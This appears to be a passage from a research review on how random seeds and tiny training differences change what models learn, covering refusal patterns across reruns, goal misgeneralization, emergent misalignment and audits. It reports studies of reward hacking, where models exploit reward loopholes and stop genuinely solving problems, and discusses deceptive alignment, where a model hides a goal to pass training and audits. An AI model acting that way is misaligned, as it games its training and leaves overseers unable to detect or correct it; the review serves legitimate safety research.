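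Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, trained a simulated two-legged robot to run using three common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3. All three had performed similarly up to 30% of the way through training, when the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold for ten steps. PPO's performance then collapsed and never recovered, while SAC and TD3 continued to learn.

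Feedback may explain this difference. PPO learns from what the current version of the network has just done, so a damaged network produces poor training data. In these experiments, SAC and TD3 stored up to a million earlier experiences and could keep learning from them. The algorithms also differ in other ways, though, and the experiment doesn't show which difference is responsible. The researchers suggest that random exploration protects training from collapse, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their PPO setup explicitly rewarded randomness and their TD3 setup did not.

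A tenfold rise in the learning rate is also not a tiny difference. The experiment shows that a brief disturbance can have a lasting effect, but it doesn't show that rounding errors can make PPO collapse.

Language models trained with reinforcement learning have so far had quite similar average scores across seeds. Most of the recent evidence concerns GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), scores on six mathematics tests had a standard deviation of about 0.45 points across three seeds, for models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% on another six mathematics tests. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a model to find the right place to click on a screen, and three runs scored within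 0.9 points of each other, even though the seed also changed which examples the model was trained on.

Accuracy may be stable because these runs are rewarded for it. Properties that affect the reward less directly can vary more. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-weight model averaged 68.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Their responses averaged 9,256 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,076, or about 12% of the mean. A 3-billion-weight model also varied by about 12% in length but only 0.7 points in accuracy.

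The range of problems a model can solve may also vary separately from its accuracy. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tested three GRPO runs on competition mathematics. With one attempt per problem, they solved 8.4%, 7.6% and 8.7%. With 256 attempts, they solved 43.3%, 47.8% and 44.4% at least once, so the run with the lowest single-attempt accuracy solved the most problems. The percentages at 256 attempts are consistent with a set of 90 problems, which would make the largest gap between runs four problems.

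The results varied more when the model worked as an agent that receives information while still thinking. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports standard deviations of 5, 6 and 12 points for three kinds of task, again with three runs. The main test had only 200 tasks in total, so part of this variation may be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning can amplify some small differences in the starting model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used a task in which a model could earn the reward either by solving a problem or by exploiting a flaw in how the reward was calculated. Some models learned to exploit the flaw on their own. Others normally did not, but did when their earlier fine-tuning data had included a very small amount of cheating. Some models stopped solving the problems even though they could. This fits the equation above, in which a method that earns a high reward spreads only if the model sometimes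 produces it. Unlike a change in the seed, though, the small difference here was in the content of the training data, and it favoured one particular behaviour.

### When people judge behaviour case by case

Two training runs can have the same average refusal rate but refuse different requests, just as they can have the same average accuracy but get different questions wrong. These differences matter more for refusals, because refusing one harmful request doesn't make answering another less harmful.

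Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied how consistent refusals are between training runs. (A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to answer a request that it should refuse.) They started with 75 language models of one billion weights each, trained on 25 pretraining datasets with three seeds per dataset. They then gave each model the same post-training, which is further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests, with two different seeds. This produced 150 models.

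They sampled 20 responses per request from every model and calculated how often the model failed to refuse each one. To compare two models, they correlated these rates across all the requests. Because 20 responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, even two identical models would not have a correlation of exactly 1. The researchers therefore divided the measured correlation r by the reliability of the two sets of rates:

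corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' results. Each measures how closely the results from one half of a model's responses match those from the other half, adjusted to the full 20 responses. For example, if r is 0.80 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is about 0.84.

| What the two models shared | Average corrected correlation |
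|---|---|
| Pretraining run (different post-training seeds) | 0.984 |
| Pretraining dataset only (different pretraining seeds) | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A correlation of 0.984 means one model's pattern of refusals accounts for about 97% of the variance in the other's. A correlation of 0.811 accounts for about 66%, and 0.779 for about 61%. So a new pretraining seed changed the pattern much more than a new post-training seed did, and changing the dataset as well changed it only slightly more. The order was the same for all 25 datasets.

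The gap between the first two rows also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million weights. It was nearly the same when the researchers used different safety data in post-training. The program that labelled the responses missed many refusals, but two of the researchers labelled responses from four of the models by hand and found a similar gap.

### Repeating pretraining from the same seed

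A shared pretraining seed gives two runs the same starting weights and data order. To test whether that is enough to produce similar refusals, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed. The three runs, including the original, had an average pairwise correlation of 0.844. That is much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on this dataset than to the 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run.

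The two reruns also used the same hardware and software, so they differed during pretraining only through tiny rounding differences from hardware nondeterminism. Their correlation was 0.851, a drop of 0.134 from 0.985. A new seed caused a drop of 0.171, so the rounding differences had nearly four fifths of the effect of a new seed.

Sharing only part of what the seed determines didn't raise the correlation between models. In further runs, the correlation was 0.822 for models that shared only their starting weights, 0.822 for models that shared only their data order, and 0.823 for models that shared neither.

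This is the most direct evidence that tiny differences during pretraining can change how a language model behaves in individual cases. The evidence is narrow, because the researchers repeated only one of the 75 pretraining runs from its own seed. Their margins of error cover variation across requests, but not across pretraining runs.

### How often models refuse

The pretraining dataset mattered more for how often models refused than for which requests they refused. It accounted for about 49% of the variance between models in average refusal rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed. These shares are uncertain, and the dataset's could be anywhere from 12% to 70%.

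The two results are compatible because a correlation does not depend on the overall level. If one model answers every request exactly twice as often as another, their correlation is still 1. A new post-training seed can therefore change how often a model refuses while leaving the pattern across requests almost intact.

Comparing datasets by training one model on each is risky even if only the average matters. When Chang and colleagues picked one model per dataset, 23.4% of pairwise comparisons gave the opposite order from the averages over all six models. A single model's average rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference between datasets. With three pretraining runs per dataset, the standard error fell to 1.99 points.

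Seeds can also affect how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on harmless instruction data, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They measured how many of 440 harmful requests each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, a model with one billion weights fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

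Some of that nine-point gap may be noise, because the models chose their words partly at random. But with 440 requests, this noise would typically produce a gap of less than five points among five equally harmful models. This is the most extreme of several comparisons, so the seed usually has a smaller effect. Fraser and colleagues point out that a researcher who fine-tuned only one model could have drawn a different conclusion about whether more random responses are more harmful.

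Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, looked at 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a higher estimate after reading an irrelevant high number. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two instruction datasets with three seeds. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. On average, though, the biases varied only slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did.

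The overall pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. Grouping the fine-tuned models by pretrained model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping them by instruction dataset. This score is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are perfectly separate, so even the grouping by pretrained model was loose. The same tendency appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned.

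This fits Chang's finding that post-training leaves much of a model's earlier character in place. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and pretraining data as well as in the randomness of training, so Itzhak and colleagues can't tell how much of the pattern would change if someone pretrained the same model again.

### Does the effect shrink in larger models?

Larger models don't consistently vary less between training runs. The bigger Qwen model learned the multiple-choice format more reliably, and Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger language models grew more alike late in training. But in the grammar experiment, the larger networks split more sharply between two rules. BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, yet its accuracy varied more between runs on photographs with changed contrast. The effect of size probably depends on whether the larger model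 and its data determine which behavior the network learns.

The evidence is strongest for underspecification. Researchers have found it in image, text and speech models, using up to 100 runs of the same recipe, and a few smaller comparisons include models with 8 and 35 billion weights. The evidence for two-cluster outcomes is statistically strong, with 80 or more seeds per setting, but it comes from small networks and from language models with partly randomized weights.

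The refusal study has a clear result across many models, but all of them come from one family and none has more than a billion weights. The evidence is weakest for reinforcement learning. PPO collapsed after a large disturbance in a simulated robot, and the language-model results mostly rest on three seeds and models with up to 7 billion weights. None of these experiments flipped a single bit before reinforcement learning and followed both runs to the end.

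## Would a rerun learn the same objective?

Nobody yet knows whether rerunning a large language model's training would produce the same learned objective, because hardly anyone has tested it. In experiments with small game-playing agents, some training recipes led to the same goal with every seed the researchers tried, while with others the goal depended on the seed.

### What the alignment argument expects

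Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, set out the argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He worries about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal. Throughout training, such a model does exactly what a model with the intended goal would do, so the training data can't determine which of the two a developer gets. The outcome depends on the inductive biases of training, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

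Hubinger considers two scenarios. If path dependence is high, runs of the same training recipe can produce very different models, depending on what each one learned first. If it is low, similar recipes all lead to essentially the same simple solution. He expects runs to behave alike on the training data in both scenarios. In new situations, a rerun might act on a different goal if path dependence is high, but not if it is low.

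Hubinger guesses that training favours deception whether or not reruns agree, though for different reasons. In the high-path-dependence scenario, a network first learns rough stand-ins for the intended goal, such as "go right" in a game where the prize is always on the right. Making a stand-in exactly right takes many small improvements. He argues that turning it into a long-term goal improves performance faster, because a model with almost any long-term goal then has a reason to pretend to share the intended one during training. In the low-path-dependence scenario, he compares only the finished models. A complicated intended goal takes a lot of information to specify, while a deceptive model can have any simple goal, although its extra reasoning makes it slower. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought both scenarios were plausible.

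In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger ask whether "goal" and "deceptiveness" would vary across runs of a more capable system. They imagine an agent that, in half of its runs, learns the wrong stand-in, and ask whether a developer could tell halfway through training which kind of run it was. This requires consistency over time, where the half-trained model predicts the finished one, rather than consistency between runs, where one run predicts another. Talk of "high" and "low" path dependence assumes that a training recipe with more consistency over time has less consistency between runs, and Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether that is true.

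Joseph Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), thinks the term lumps too much together. He separates three questions:

1. Would the same recipe give an importantly different result from different starting weights?
2. Would a slightly different recipe give an importantly different result?
3. Does the result depend on training having to build the network step by step, instead of jumping straight to a finished one?

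Differences between training runs don't settle whether the path of training matters. According to one theory, training works roughly like drawing random weights until a network happens to fit the data. The path would then be irrelevant, but two runs could still differ because each would be a separate draw. Carlsmith therefore thinks this theory is also compatible with the differences between McCoy's BERT models, which Hubinger cites as evidence of high path dependence. Conversely, the path could matter even if every run reached the same result, because they might all have to build it in the same order. Carlsmith guesses that the path does matter.

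Agreement between runs would not necessarily be good. Carlsmith expects a model's values to be closer to those of its successor, or of another company's similarly trained model, than to those of a given human. Models with similar values might help each other gain power without making a deal. He also thinks different kinds of training could make models' motivations very different.

### Why weights and test scores don't settle it

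A one-bit change can lead a training run to very different weights, but the network may still learn the same goal. Very different weights can compute the same function, as when two networks differ only in the order of their neurons. Two networks can also share a goal without computing the same function, just as two chess programs may choose different moves while both play to win.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from similar test scores that the goals are the same. The training loss depends on the weights θ only through the network's outputs f on the N training examples:

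L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, with input xᵢ and correct answer yᵢ. If two objectives lead to the same action in every training situation, networks that pursue them equally well have the same loss, even if they would act differently elsewhere. An ordinary test can't distinguish these networks either, because its examples are like the training examples. Fehlauer and colleagues saw late convergence in larger language models, but they measured it on ordinary text, where different objectives may well lead to the same words, so it doesn't show that the models learned the same objective.

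### A toy case

Suppose a robot learns to carry parcels to a loading bay that is always painted yellow. Objective A is "go to the loading bay" and objective B is "go to the yellow area". In training they lead to the same actions, and chance selects B with probability p. If every run performs perfectly by its own objective, the results for p = 20% look like this:

| Situation | Average success | Standard deviation between runs |
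|---|---|---|
| Training and ordinary tests (the bay is yellow) | 100% | 0 points |
| New warehouse (the bay is grey and something else is yellow) | 80% | 40 points |

In the new warehouse, each run succeeds either always or never. If p is the probability that a run never succeeds, the success rate across runs has mean 1 − p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), but we cannot estimate p from the test scores.

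Counting how often two runs disagree in everyday use wouldn't help much either. Two runs have different objectives with probability 2p(1 − p), or 32% here. If A and B lead to different behavior in only 1% of everyday situations, two runs with different objectives would disagree in only 1% of cases. That would be easy to overlook, since Jordan's well-trained image classifiers disagreed on about 5% of photographs without any comparable difference in objectives.

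In Hubinger's low path dependence scenario, p is close to 0 or 1, so reruns learn the same objective. If p is close to 1, that objective is the wrong one.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created a similar situation with real networks in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, training 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every string in the training data was properly nested, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore get every answer right by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. All 270 were at least 99% accurate on new strings of the same two kinds.

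The researchers then tested them on strings such as )(, which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested. Most networks fell into one of two clusters, one for each rule. Networks in a third, smaller cluster judged these strings by their first bracket alone, a shortcut they didn't use on familiar strings.

Chance only partly explained which rule a network learned. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of settings with 15 seeds each. The number of layers and the amount of weight decay mattered most. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed. A rule for classifying brackets is also much simpler than a goal, which has to guide a series of actions.

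### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The first experiments on learned goals found the same wrong goal across runs. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end. They found similar failures in three other games and report that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds. Those runs almost certainly had very different weights, so diverging weights don't always imply diverging goals.

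In one of the other games, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it picked the gem 89% of the time. It seemed to have learned the colour instead of the shape. Hubinger's example of a consistent inductive bias is a similar choice between colour and shape in an image classifier, where he says training always finds the colour.

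The maze result was less consistent with more seeds. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) simplified the maze to cut each training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained more than 1,000 agents. In each experiment they varied only the seed, which determined the starting weights and the training mazes. They tested every agent in the same 1,000 new mazes.

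In the original test, most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the green line, while others still preferred the gem. Most could still navigate well, so they hadn't failed to learn the task.

The likely explanation is how the agents receive colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on the red grid can detect a yellow gem but hardly a green line, while one that relies on the green grid can detect both. In mazes with plain black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between those that preferred a red line and those that preferred a green one.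 This preference accounted for about 56% of the variance in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line. The apparent general bias towards colour therefore depended partly on which grid an agent happened to rely on, which varied with the seed.

Some behaviours were much rarer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line and gave each one 11 tests with different pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. The researchers searched many combinations for outliers, so finding some isn't surprising. But each test covered 1,000 mazes, so a strong preference is unlikely to be noise. If one run in 512 turns out like this, ten reruns would have about a 2% chance of including one.

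The "goal" in these experiments is just the object or place an agent heads for. We don't know whether the results carry over to systems that make long-term plans.

### What the seed changes in language models

Chang's study of refusals is the most careful comparison of repeated pretraining runs, but it provides little evidence about any broader goal. Chang and colleagues note that earlier research had compared refusals within one run or between quite different models, but never between runs that used the same data recipe.

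The closest thing to a test of goals in language models concerns emergent misalignment. This is the tendency of some models to become harmful in general after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with two seeds each. They fine-tuned every model once on insecure code and once on secure code, and then had it complete 240 neutral sentences three times each. One sentence began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored on average:

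| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Two models showed the effect with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither. A significant effect with one seed but not the other doesn't prove that the seeds differ. In the three mixed cases, the first seed's effect was in the same direction as the second's but smaller. The second seed also gave the larger effect in the two models that showed it with both. If the same seed number gives every model the same data order, that order could explain part of this pattern, but the same seed would also give the larger effect in all five models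 by chance about one time in 16.

Both seeds started from the same pretrained model, so the study didn't test the effect of repeating the pretraining, where Chang's team found the larger differences. A single score can also hide differences between runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours they showed. Nobody seems to have compared seeds this way.

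Repeated runs can also learn the same unwanted behavior at different times. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated. They collected 325 reinforcement learning runs in which models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion weights learned to solve programming problems in environments with a deliberate loophole. For each run, they recorded the first step at which at least half of the model's answers exploited the loophole. This step varied substantially between runs of the same recipe. When they used five runs to estimate the median step for five others of the same recipe, the estimate was off by 23.5% on average. If a developer stops training at a fixed step, the seed could therefore determine whether the model exploits the loophole in most of its answers.

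This is very little evidence for an important question. The agents trained with hundreds of seeds are tiny, and the large language models were trained with only two seeds each. None of these studies tested whether a model has a long-term goal that it conceals, which is the case Hubinger is most worried about.

### Unpredictable doesn't mean steerable

Even if noise can change which objective a run learns, it doesn't follow that a small deliberate change could make the run learn the right one. Similarly, a slight draught can change how a tossed coin lands, but nobody can use a draught to get heads on demand.

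Suppose a run learns objective A if d + ε is positive and B if it is negative, where d is the developer's push and ε is random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The chance of getting A is then

P(A) = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without a push the chance is 50%. A push of 0.1σ raises it only to 54%, while a push of 2σ raises it to 98%. If the developer could repeat each run with exactly the same noise, the smaller push would change the outcome in 4% of runs. So a run can be demonstrably sensitive to a push that hardly improves the odds. And if the developer doesn't know which direction leads to A, even a large push is as likely to hurt as to help.

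Developers want training to respond to deliberate changes and ignore noise. Hebbar and Hubinger describe one way this could happen, in which a run commits early to one of a few stable types of solution. A small disturbance then fades, while a large one moves the run to another type, where it stays, so early corrections would last. If noise can still change a run's type at any time, it could also undo a correction. Outcomes vary between seeds in both cases.

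Changing the data has worked better than nudging the weights, because researchers know which way to change it. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, and the agents became much more likely to pursue it. Running to the end no longer earned the reward in those levels, so it stopped being equivalent to getting the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to find coins anywhere even when the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of the level. In a maze where the prize was originally always in one corner, however, agents kept heading for that corner unless the prize's position varied over quite a large area during training.

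This kind of correction requires the developer to know in which situations the objectives call for different actions. It doesn't work in Hubinger's worst case, where a deceptive model behaves as intended in every situation that training covers. Adding more situations to training therefore produces no difference in behavior to correct.

Someone with a good model of how training unfolds can also steer it. For each training problem, Deng's simulator tracks how likely the language model is to solve it properly, exploit the loophole or do neither. At each step, the simulator draws a batch of answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using a rule learned from real runs. The rule allows answers to one problem to affect behaviour on others. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict training under eight unseen recipes for the larger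 one. The predicted median step was off by 11.3%, about half the error of the estimate from five real runs, though part of both errors comes from chance variation in the runs used for comparison.

They then used the simulator to look for a better order in which to present the same problems. Runs with the chosen orders lasted 96.6% longer before hacking became dominant, while going from easy to hard problems made hacking worse. The researchers could shift the whole distribution of outcomes, although individual runs remained unpredictable. They did not show that reordering the problems would keep hacking from eventually becoming dominant.

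Attempts to steer emergent misalignment have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became harmful more generally. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, a model saved earlier in fine-tuning showed no significant misalignment and had at least 90% of the coding skill. The last safe point varied with the seed. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. So a developer would have to check each run instead of copying the stopping point from a previous one.

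Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a different solution by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong example of a run that fitted the narrow task equally well but was better aligned in general. Training may not have been able to reach such a solution, or reaching it might have required changing something other than the schedule.

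Surface details of the training data can matter more than expected. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately. But when the researchers standardized the data without changing its meaning, models repeatedly became misaligned and realigned. A developer who saw only the first result might have attributed the reversal to the examples' content, when it came partly from their form.

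### How much a few runs can establish

Suppose a developer trains n models with different seeds, and none shows a certain trait. If each run has probability q of producing the trait, the chance of seeing none is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without the trait | 95% upper bound on its rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
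| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A recipe that produces a trait more than half the time could still yield three runs without it. If none of a larger number n of runs shows the trait, the 95% upper confidence bound on the trait's frequency is roughly 3/n.

Conversely, if all n runs show a trait, its rate is at least 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, which is 22% for two runs. The rate of misalignment could therefore be as low as 22% for the two models that became misaligned with both seeds, and as high as 78% for the seven that did so with neither. These bounds are based only on each model's own two runs, so a clear pattern across similar models can justify a stronger conclusion.

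Testing one model more thoroughly doesn't narrow these bounds. The usual error bar on a test score covers variation from the choice of questions but leaves out variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found that the variation between runs was about twice as large as the variation from the choice of questions.

The bounds also assume that the test always detects the trait. If it detects the trait in only a share s of the models that have it, the upper bound must be divided by s. With ten clean runs and a test that catches half of the cases, the rate could be as high as 52%. A model that conceals its goal might pass nearly every test, which would make s close to zero, and clean runs would then give little reassurance.

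Training a frontier model even ten times is impractical for most purposes. Zhao and colleagues call training with many random seeds prohibitively expensive at large scale. Rerunning fine-tuning costs less than rerunning pretraining, but the fine-tuning reruns all share whatever the original pretraining run produced.

### Auditing a model or vouching for a recipe

One reply is that only the deployed model needs to be safe. Users never interact with the models that other seeds would have produced, and every copy of the deployed model has the same weights. If an audit could show that this model has the intended objective, it wouldn't matter whether a rerun would have learned a different one.

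The reply is correct but incomplete, and it favours methods that examine a particular network. Li's bracket classifiers are an encouraging example. Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar strings from how it distributed its attention over familiar ones. Some of these attention patterns worked against the rule they predicted, so the researchers could predict the behaviour without fully understanding how the network produced it. But they could check the method only because they had hundreds of networks that had learned different rules, so auditing a single model still depends on having studied many.

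Real audits also miss things, and then the recipe matters even for a single model. Suppose a recipe produces a bad objective with probability p, and an audit catches a share s of the bad models and passes all the good ones. The chance that a model which passed is bad is

p(1 − s) / [ p(1 − s) + (1 − p) ]

With p = 20% and s = 90%, this chance is 2.4%. With p = 1%, it is 0.1%. If the audit catches nothing, the chance remains p, which depends on the training recipe. Hubinger expects that tests offering a model an apparent chance to misbehave will catch some early deceptive models, but will stop working as models get better at recognizing such tests.

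Developers also rely on claims about recipes more than the reply suggests. They regularly replace their models and often test a safety method on small models before using it on a large one. In both cases, they assume that a result from one run will hold for another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of a model's behaviour may be true of one checkpoint but fail when someone retrains the model with a new seed.

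A developer could also train several models and deploy whichever does best in the audit. This helps only if a good result carries over to new situations, which wasn't always true of the robust networks in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*.

When a model fails its audit, Hubinger advises against simply training it until the audit stops finding deception, since this may only teach it to hide the deception better. Starting again with a new seed avoids that problem, but it works only if the recipe sometimes produces a good objective. If p is 50%, the next run has an even chance of producing one. If p is close to 1, every rerun will probably have the same fault, and the developer needs a different recipe.
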